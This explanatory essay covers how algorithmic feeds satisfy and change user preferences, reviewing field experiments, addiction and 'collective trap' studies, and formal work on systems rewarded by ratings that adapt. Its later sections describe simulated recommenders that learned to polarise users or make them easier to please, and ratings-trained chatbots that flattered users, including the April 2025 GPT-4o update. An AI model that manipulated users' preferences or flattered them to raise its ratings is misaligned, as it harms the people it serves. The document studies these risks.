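Algorithmic feeds, the personalised streams of posts on platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and X, partly satisfy users' preferences and partly change them. They keep people on the platform longer than feeds that show the newest posts first, and in one study people liked the posts slightly more. They can also change whom people follow, and in another experiment they changed some of users' political opinions. Many users would still like to spend less time on these platforms, or would prefer that nobody had them.

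### How a feed chooses what to show

Platforms train models on people's past reactions to posts to predict how each user will react to each new one. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting, and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). TikTok reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

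A common way to combine such predictions is to add them up with weights. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability that a user reacts to a post in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the platform gives to that reaction, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A post insulting the user's favourite politician has a 2% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.6 = 0.62. The post ranks above the photo in her feed, even if she would reply only to say how much she hates it.

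Platforms also survey users about particular posts and offer buttons such as "Show less". According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' survey answers and use the predictions to rank posts, and that this can improve retention. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so engagement still has much more influence on ranking.

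A feed gives each person different options based on their past reactions and keeps changing those options as they react, whereas a bank that installed a cash machine gave all its customers the same new option and left it there for years. If someone watches a video about marathons to the end, the feed may show them three more, and watching those will count as further evidence that they like running.

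This also makes feeds harder to study. Researchers could compare petrol customers in New Jersey and Oregon with those in other states, but hardly any two feed users have the same options. Researchers usually compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranked feed on 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the feed would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. They also described the author's emotions and their own.

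| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about her political opponents | −0.17 |

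All these differences are statistically significant. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But users said they liked its tweets only slightly more overall, and they liked its political tweets less. A system that learns from engagement can therefore keep people's attention while doing little to give them what they say they want.

The researchers also tried ranking by stated preference. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted from the roughly twenty that person had judged. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. It also had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards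 opponents, the researchers greatly reduced that hostility without showing people more from their own side.

Stated preferences have other weaknesses as a guide. People may give answers that make them look good. To reduce this, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults whose behaviour differed from their stated preferences to design a feed for an imaginary person. People may also not have thought through what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviewed users about their wishes, suggesting refinements and raising awkward cases. Of those users, 48% preferred the resulting feed to a baseline and 29% preferred the baseline.

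The Twitter study describes a single moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the study's chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that a ranked feed has shown them.

### Turning the ranked feed off

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left others with the usual ranked one. The experiment included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and ran from October to December 2020, around the American presidential election, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

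People with the usual feed, which ranks posts by engagement, spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological feed reduced daily time on the platforms by about a fifth (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). On Facebook, it also cut uncivil posts by 43% but increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%.

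Even so, the researchers found no significant change over three months in how polarised people were on the issues, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they knew about politics. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a related experiment that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

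Three months may have been too short to change anyone's mind, or the election may have been a hard time to do it. Political posts made up only 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds. Their friends still had ranked feeds, which could affect what those friends saw and shared. Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked with the academics on the studies. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, though he called the work rigorous.

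Another possible explanation is that the participants had already used the ranked feed for years. Turning it off shows the effect of losing it, which may differ from the effect of first getting it.

### Turning it on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm off for ranked-feed users and on for chronological-feed users.

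| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Disliking Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

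The effects of turning the algorithm on are all statistically significant, and the effects of turning it off are not. If turning it off undid its influence, the second column would be roughly the reverse of the first. On an index of all the political opinions, turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A full reversal would be about −0.12, but the estimated effect of turning it off was +0.02.

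However, nobody in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again. The first column covers 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the second covers 3,759 who had been using the ranked one. The first group was older and better educated, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found an effect in only one direction. They acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they could not measure, such as how much control people want over what they see.

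The accounts people followed probably explain part of the result. People who got the ranked feed began to follow more conservative political activists, and following an account adds its posts to the chronological feed too. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout, a relative increase of 60%. This estimate comes from the small number of participants who ran a browser extension, but it suggests that switching back to the chronological setting would not have restored people's old feeds.

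The same mechanism could help explain the results from Facebook and Instagram. After years with a ranked feed, users had probably followed accounts it suggested, and they kept following those accounts after losing the feed. But the platforms also differ. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones in 2023, and politics was a larger part of the conversation there. The experiment on X had no significant effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents.

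### Do feeds discover tastes or create them?

Feeds may mostly reveal tastes that people already have. Later studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, not through recommendations as many people had feared. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* similarly suggests, based on the Meta experiments, that the algorithm may not be to blame for political polarisation. Even on X, people chose whether to follow the activists they came across. Like the London commuters who tried a new route during the strike, some may have found something they would have liked all along.

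Discovery may well explain much of what people follow, but it doesn't easily explain the changes in opinion. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 41% of those who switched to the ranked feed disliked Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who did not. Switching was assigned at random, so the ranked feed probably caused the difference. Those who switched may have changed their minds because they learned something, but the ranked feed showed them 58% fewer posts from news organisations, so it is hard to be confident that they were better informed.

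The feed also affects what people discover. Switching to X's ranked feed made people more likely to follow conservative accounts but not liberal ones. Some might have found liberal accounts they liked if the algorithm had promoted those instead. A feed can therefore satisfy a real taste and still influence which tastes a person develops.

These experiments are strong evidence that feeds change behaviour, such as how long people stay. The evidence that they change opinions is weaker, since the effect appeared on X but not on Facebook or Instagram. There is even less evidence on whether using a feed changes what people want from it. This would be an induced preference shift, a change in a person's preferences caused by the system being trained to satisfy them. Simulated recommenders can produce such shifts, but the simulations don't show how common they are among real users.

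The experiment on X measured people's use of the platform, their wellbeing and their politics. People who got the ranked feed were less likely to cut back on X, but they may not have liked the feed any better. The researchers could have learned more by letting everyone choose a feed at the end. If people who had spent seven weeks with the ranked feed chose it more often than those who had not, the experience would have changed their preference or given them a habit.

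### Habit and self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, separate habit from lack of self-control. They call it habit when using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem when she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

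To measure habit, researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. If people had no habits, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

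To measure self-control, Allcott and colleagues let some participants set daily time limits that took effect the next day and usually couldn't be overridden immediately. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who always used her phone as much as she had planned would have little reason to pay for these limits.

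The two problems make each other worse. The researchers' model represents habit as a stock $s_t$ that builds up with use $x_t$ and fades over time:

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t),$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. If a person gives in to temptation and watches for an extra half hour today, she adds to the stock and so wants to watch more next week. Removing self-control problems would therefore save more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved directly. The model puts the long-run figure at 48 minutes a day, or 31% of total use. A feed trained to increase viewing time would count those minutes as a success, although people would not have chosen them in advance.

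Individuals differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It also points out that habit alone need not make anyone worse off, since people may use an app more because they have learned to get more out of it. People can also overuse something that benefits them overall. The brief estimates that self-control problems with social media cost Americans about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms provide benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion.

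These estimates are uncertain. The participants were not representative of American adults, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became as popular as they are now. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, so adding the tool to a phone without that guidance would probably have a smaller effect. In March 2026, Meta and Google were found liable in *K.G.M. v. Meta* for deliberately designing addictive platforms. That decision was about the companies' conduct and did not measure what share of people's use is due to addiction.

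### Wishing that nobody had it

People may want a platform to disappear even if they have no trouble controlling their own use. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students to value TikTok and Instagram in several ways, and the students' answers could affect what they were paid. For example, a student stated the smallest payment for which she would deactivate her account for four weeks. The researchers would then draw an offer at random and make it only if it was at least that much. Her answer couldn't raise the offer, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

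Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for current users:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She leaves, and the other participants at her university are asked to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at her university leave, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

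The first and last rows may seem contradictory, but they compare using the platform with different alternatives. Let $U$ be the value to a TikTok user of using it while others do, $L$ the value of being left out, and $N$ the value of nobody having it. The first row gives $U - L = 55$ and the last gives $U - N = -24$. Subtracting the first from the second,

$$L - N = -24 - 55 = -79.$$

For the average TikTok user, being left out is therefore $79 worse than nobody having the app, while using it is only $24 worse, so she uses it. For Instagram, being left out is $53 worse than nobody having the app. Users who preferred a shutdown most often said they stayed because they feared missing out.

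Many users would rather their campus did without these platforms, but it is less clear whether most would. By the payment measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if the platform shut down on their campus. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. The two questions differ, since four weeks without TikTok on one campus is a much smaller change than a world without it.

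The students' possible doubts about whether the shutdown would happen don't seem to explain the result. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023, an earlier version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*) told them that it would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at their university joined. Participants put the chance of the Instagram shutdown at about 45% on average, but those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. A general dislike of technology doesn't seem to explain the result either, because only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps. The results might differ for older adults or children.

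A choice can depend on what everyone else has been offered, as well as on the person's own options. If TikTok had been offered to one student alone, she might have turned it down. Once her friends have it, she wants it, although her taste in videos may not have changed. If she wishes the app were gone for everyone, neither her viewing history nor her rating of each video would reveal it. Asking how much she would need to be paid to quit would not reveal it either, because the question is about quitting while her friends stay.

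This gives companies a way to increase demand without improving what they sell, by making it more unpleasant to go without. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's messaging app, which shows texts exchanged with people without iPhones in green bubbles. Someone might buy an iPhone just to avoid the stigma of the green bubbles.

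## What does a system learn to do when it is rewarded for satisfaction that adapts?

A system can learn to change the people who rate it so that they give higher ratings, even if the change does them no good. If an action lowers what customers expect and their later ratings rise, training makes that action more likely, just as it would if the service had improved. This can happen without any intention to manipulate people. The argument rests on a formal model, and the evidence in this section comes from simulations in which researchers decided how people's preferences would change.

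### A model in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score. The dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues lets the scoring change as well. It has five parts:

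- $S$, the states the world can be in
- $\Theta$, the states the person can be in, where each state $\theta$ covers anything that affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood
- $A$, the actions the system can take
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, the probability that the world and the person move to particular new states after an action
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the score that a person in state $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$

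An action can therefore change the person as well as the world. In the model, a person in any state can also score any event, including one she will meet only after she has changed. The broadband customer can score a year with the chatbot while she still expects a human to answer, and again after that year has changed her.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the system shows him the theories, he comes to believe them, and then rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100.

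The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, and the converted Bob would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by the standards of every state the person could reach.

We can't tell from the scores which Bob is right. The paper describes another person, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when tired and welcomes it once she has energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the system should leave Bob alone must be relying on something other than the scores.

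To say that a system influenced someone, we also need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy $\pi$ with an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing. If $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of states that the person goes through, the policy influences her when

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

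A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under that objective influences the person. This definition includes accidental side effects. It also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is often unclear. For the broadband company, doing nothing might mean keeping the staff. For a social media platform, it could mean a chronological feed, a random one or no feed.

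### Eight ways to decide whose score counts

A developer who accepts that people change has to decide which version of a person should score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. In the table, $r_t(\theta)$ is the score that a person in state $\theta$ gives to step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps. The system maximises the expected value of the formula unless the table gives a condition instead.

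| Objective | Formula | Idea | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$ | The person living through each moment should judge it | It pays to turn people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_H)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Any influence that wins her over by the end can pay |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_0)$ | If later changes don't count, there is no reason to cause them | It can lock in her early views, or make her later self miserable |
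| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_t(\theta)$ | Use the standards she would have had without the system | It ignores any improvement on those standards, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$, with $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Forbid influence, then serve the person as she is | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
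| Myopic reward | $r_t(\theta_t)$ | A system that ignores the future can't exploit it | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta^*)$ | Pick the right standard, $\theta^*$, and keep to it | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | $EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every $\theta$, with no such policy better for one $\theta$ and worse for none | Act only if every version of her finds it at least as good as inaction | One dissenting version can block everything |

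In the last row, $EU_\theta$ is the total score that a person in state $\theta$ would expect to give.

A system that is rewarded according to a person's initial standard may still change the person while pursuing something they wanted, even though it gains nothing from changing the standard itself. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. A system that follows his initial standard encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him because he would have approved before he became one.

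ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, avoids this because the unhappy poet would object. It does sometimes let the system act. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But in Bob's case and most of the paper's other examples, ParetoUD doesn't let the system do anything.

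Some common training methods resemble one of these rules, although their designers may not have thought of them as a choice between a user's past and present selves. A recommender that adds up clicks as they happen uses something close to real-time reward, as does a chatbot trained over long conversations on a thumbs up or down after each reply. If the user rates the whole conversation at its end, the rule is closer to final reward. A developer who learns someone's preferences once and optimises for them over many later conversations uses something like initial reward. Ordinary RLHF can be seen as final reward on a small scale, because a rater judges an answer after reading all of it, by which time it may have flattered or misled her. These matches are loose, since they depend on assumptions about what counts as a step and whether the person giving feedback is also the one whose preferences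 change.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Later work still requires someone to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that the goal is undefined without this decision, and treats influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, whose values can also shift as one generation replaces another.

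### Why planning further ahead can make influence pay

Influencing someone often lowers a system's reward at first and raises it later. In Bob's case, a system that maximises ratings as they arise loses 100 points the first time it shows him a conspiracy theory and gains 100 every time after that. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories yields a total of 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, it yields 100, compared with 30, so converting him becomes the better policy.

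Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible states of the person. The change from one to the other has to be permanent, to depend on a particular action by the system, and to follow from that action with certainty. Let $\bar r$ be the long-run average score per step, as rated at the time. If some policy earns an average $\bar r_{\text{after}}$ once the person has changed, and the best policy that never changes her earns $\bar r_{\text{without}}$, then

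$$\bar r_{\text{after}} > \bar r_{\text{without}}$$

is enough to make influence optimal over a sufficiently long horizon, meaning the number of steps the system takes into account.

The proof works because the system loses points only once when it changes her, but gains points at every later step. If changing her loses 1,000 points and then adds one extra point per step, a system that plans 2,000 steps ahead will change her, while one that plans only 100 steps ahead will leave her alone. The theorem requires only that the score be higher after the change, whether the person became wiser, more skilled or easier to fool.

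Shortening the horizon removes only some of these incentives. Suppose a recommender can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait, a headline that promises more than the article delivers. The user scores the clickbait higher at first, then loses trust in the recommendations and gives lower scores to everything. A system that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait because the loss of trust comes later, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

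But a horizon long enough to capture the harm from clickbait might also be long enough to reward making users addicted, which takes time. So the best horizon for preventing one kind of influence can be the wrong one for another. In a deliberately artificial example from the paper, influence is always optimal when the horizon is an odd number of steps and never when it is even.

### Ten periods of ratings

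This could affect a company's choice between staff and a machine. Customers in the earlier example rated the staff 8. They rated the machine 5 at first and 7 once they had adapted, either because they had learned to use it or because they had come to expect less.

Suppose that being served by staff costs the customer two points more per period than using the machine does, in waiting time or price. She then rates the staff at 6 overall. A system has to choose one of the two services for ten periods, and she adapts to the machine after the first. If the system adds up her ratings as they arise, it gets

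$$\text{staff: } 10 \times 6 = 60, \qquad \text{machine: } 5 + 9 \times 7 = 68.$$

After $n$ periods, the totals are $6n$ for the staff and $7n - 2$ for the machine. The staff are ahead after one period, the totals are equal after two, and the machine is ahead from the third onwards. A system that looks one period ahead would keep the staff, but one that looks ten periods ahead would replace them.

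At the start, the customer would disagree with the longer plan. By her standard at that point, the machine is worth 5 in every period, so she would prefer the staff by 60 to 50. Whether she would still disagree later depends on why the rating rose. In the earlier model, a rating is 7 plus the quality the customer gets minus the quality she expects, and here the staff's rating also loses two points for the extra cost.

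| Who scores all ten periods | Staff | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| The customer as she is in each period | 60 | 68 |
| The customer as she was at the start | 60 | 50 |
| The adapted customer, if she gained skill | 60 | 70 |
| The adapted customer, if her expectations fell | 80 | 70 |

If she gained skill, her expectations haven't changed, so she rates the machine at 7 and the staff at 6. Her later self prefers the machine, while her earlier self prefers the staff. The case is normatively ambiguous, although much of the disagreement comes from treating skill as part of her standard. If the developer instead modeled skill as a fact about the world, like a faster machine, the machine would also total 5 + 9 × 7 = 68 by her original standard, and her two selves would agree. The DR-MDP doesn't determine which treatment is right, so a developer could create or remove a conflict by choosing how to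 model her skill.

If her expectations have fallen to 5, she also rates the machine at 7, but she would rate the staff at 7 + 8 − 5 − 2 = 8. She prefers the staff both before she adapts, by 60 to 50, and after, by 80 to 70. The system still chooses the machine, because it compares a 7 for the machine from a customer who expects little with a 6 for the staff from one who expects more.

Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A person initially scores inaction 5 and influence 0. After being influenced, he scores them 25 and 20. He prefers inaction by five points in both states, but a system that adds up the scores he gives at each step will influence him, because over ten steps it can earn 185 points that way, compared with 50 for inaction. They take this as a reason to doubt that scores from different times can simply be added together.

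The result is stranger if the company may switch back. Suppose it uses the machine for one period, lowers everyone's expectations, and then brings back the staff. If expectations stay low, the total is

$$5 + 9 \times 8 = 77.$$

This beats using only the staff or only the machine. The best strategy is to disappoint people once and then collect high ratings for the service they had before. This strategy depends heavily on expectations staying low. If expectations recovered after one period with the staff, the best plan would be to use the machine for nine periods and the staff for the last, for a total of 5 + 8 × 7 + 8 = 69.

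Most of the eight objectives lead the system to the same choice whether the customer gained skill or lowered her expectations. Suppose inaction means keeping the staff, and the system has to make one choice for all ten periods. In both cases, it chooses the machine under real-time reward and final reward, and the staff under initial reward, natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward, myopic reward and ParetoUD. Only privileged reward can lead to different choices, and only if the developer picks the adapted customer's standard. The system then chooses the machine if she gained skill and the staff if her expectations fell.

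Ratings can also rise because unhappy customers leave. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can improve its predictions by driving away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 customers rated the machine at 7, and the other 40 rated it at 2 and left. The average rating is again 5 at first and 7 after they leave, so a system that adds up the average rating in each period gets 68 for the machine and 60 for the staff. If it added up every customer's rating instead, it would get 4,280 for the machine and 6,000 for the staff, because customers who have left add nothing to the total.

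The example makes several assumptions:

- **Speed.** Customers adapt after one period. If they took five, the two totals would be equal at 60, and if they took longer the staff would win.
- **Cost.** The staff cost the customer two extra points. At one extra point they would win by 70 to 68, and no horizon would be long enough to change that. A supplier could therefore tip the result towards the machine by making the queue longer.
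- **Expectations.** Customers keep expecting a quality of 7 for as long as staff serve them. If they got used to good service and came to expect 8, the staff's total would fall to 6 + 9 × 5 = 51.
- **Scale.** A point means the same in every period, and later points count as much as earlier ones.

These assumptions are simpler than real life, but a company implicitly makes them when it adds up a year of ratings and compares the totals.

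### Simulated users who became easier to please

In the worked example, a person did the planning, but simulations can test whether a learning algorithm finds such a plan from reward alone. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a recommender that shows a simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earns a reward when the user clicks. Each user has a probability of clicking on articles from each source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds.

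The researchers also designed their users so that seeing an article from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. They based this on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

They used Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward from each possible action, to train the recommender on five users ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It learned a plan with three stages. In roughly the first quarter of the articles, it tried different sources to find out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed left-wing users the left-wing articles they had become more likely to click on. It did the same with right-wing users, with the sides swapped.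 It had no way to polarise the centrist and showed that user what they already liked.

The middle stage is like the company that disappoints its customers once. It can increase total clicks even though it loses some at first. Suppose that eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking from 40% to 75%. Showing her 30 left-wing articles from the start would produce 12 clicks on average. Showing her the eight right-wing articles first, each with a 10% chance of a click, would produce 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3.

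Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. The recommender also used its three-stage plan on users it hadn't been trained on.

The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can find such a plan when one exists, but not how often one exists, because the researchers built in the polarisation and left out nearly everything else about real users. The gain from tampering was also small. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third and then kept to whichever source had done best earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to tampering even though a less manipulative policy would have done about as well.

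Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found a similar effect with users who tend to adopt whatever preferences suit what they expect the recommender to offer. They compared a long-horizon recommender with a short-sighted one, scoring the items users chose by their preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

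| Standard used to score the chosen items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender did clearly better than the short-sighted one on the usual measure of engagement, but worse by both of the other standards. It had moved users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable, so it could match them with items more reliably. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

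The researchers designed this simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, and they say this won't be true of every real setting. Whether the result is worrying also depends on which standard is right. If users had discovered something they liked better, a low score by their initial preferences would not be a concern.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-authored both papers by Carroll and colleagues, makes a stronger claim about real platforms. He argues in his book *Human Compatible* that algorithms designed to maximise clicks do so by making users more predictable. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) calls this claim bold and surprising and asks what evidence supports it. The simulations can't provide that evidence, since they assume that recommendations change preferences. The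 experiment on X described earlier is more relevant because the ranked feed changed some opinions, but it didn't test whether those changes made users easier to satisfy.

### Do real systems plan far enough ahead?

Many real systems don't plan over long periods. A recommender may just predict which post a user will react to next, and ordinary chatbot training scores one response at a time. Such systems aren't trained to accept a rating of 5 today in order to get a 7 next month. This is a good argument against the idea that today's products deliberately carry out long plans to change their users, but a less convincing argument that training never rewards such changes.

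A system can look short-sighted and still optimize for a long-term goal. Suppose a video platform predicts how long each possible recommendation will keep the user watching for the rest of the session, then picks the one with the highest prediction. It makes only one decision at a time, but each prediction includes the viewing that follows. The platform then collects data from the new recommender, retrains the predictor and repeats the process. Carroll et al. (2024) argue that, with accurate predictions and a stable environment, this cycle converges on the same policy as planning over the whole session. Real platforms rarely meet those conditions, because predictions of long-term behaviour are often poor and users and videos change. Platforms also filter and reorder what the predictor chooses.

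Selection between versions of a system can have a similar effect. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a system can give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. They trained the system to maximize only its points in the present round, so it should not have made the trade, and without selection it didn't.

They then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the systems often learned to give up half a point in one round for a better score in the next. Copies that happened to make this trade were more likely to survive and be copied, so the behaviour could spread without any individual system having to value future scores.

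The researchers found the same pattern in a simulated news recommender. Users became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and those who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Selection improved the accuracy of its predictions, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Selection increased these changes only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced them among less accurate ones. As in the other simulations, the researchers built in the assumption that recommendations would change users.

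A/B testing also selects between versions. If one version happens to lower its users' expectations and their ratings rise before the test ends, the company may choose it for those higher ratings, even if neither the model nor its developers planned this. A/B testing is only analogous to the repeated copying during training that Krueger and colleagues experimented with, but both reward a version for the effects of its earlier actions.

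The relevant horizon for an A/B test is the length of the test, however short-sighted the system itself may be. In the ten-period example, the staff would win a one-period test by 6 to 5, but the machine would win a three-period test by 19 to 18, or by 7 to 6 if the company counted only the last period. Many changes in preference may take longer than a test lasts. The broadband customers took a year to come round to the chatbot, so a two-week test would probably have counted against it. A/B tests are more likely to reward quick changes, such as a user warming to a chatbot that flatters her.

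## What has happened when chatbots were trained on users' approval?

Chatbots trained on users' approval have flattered people, and in experiments they have learned to mislead simulated users. There is good evidence that people give high ratings to answers that don't benefit them. There is less evidence that using a chatbot changes what people want, as adaptation would require, and most of it comes from trials that lasted a month or less.

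### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had realised something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

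The update combined the new reward for thumbs ratings with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

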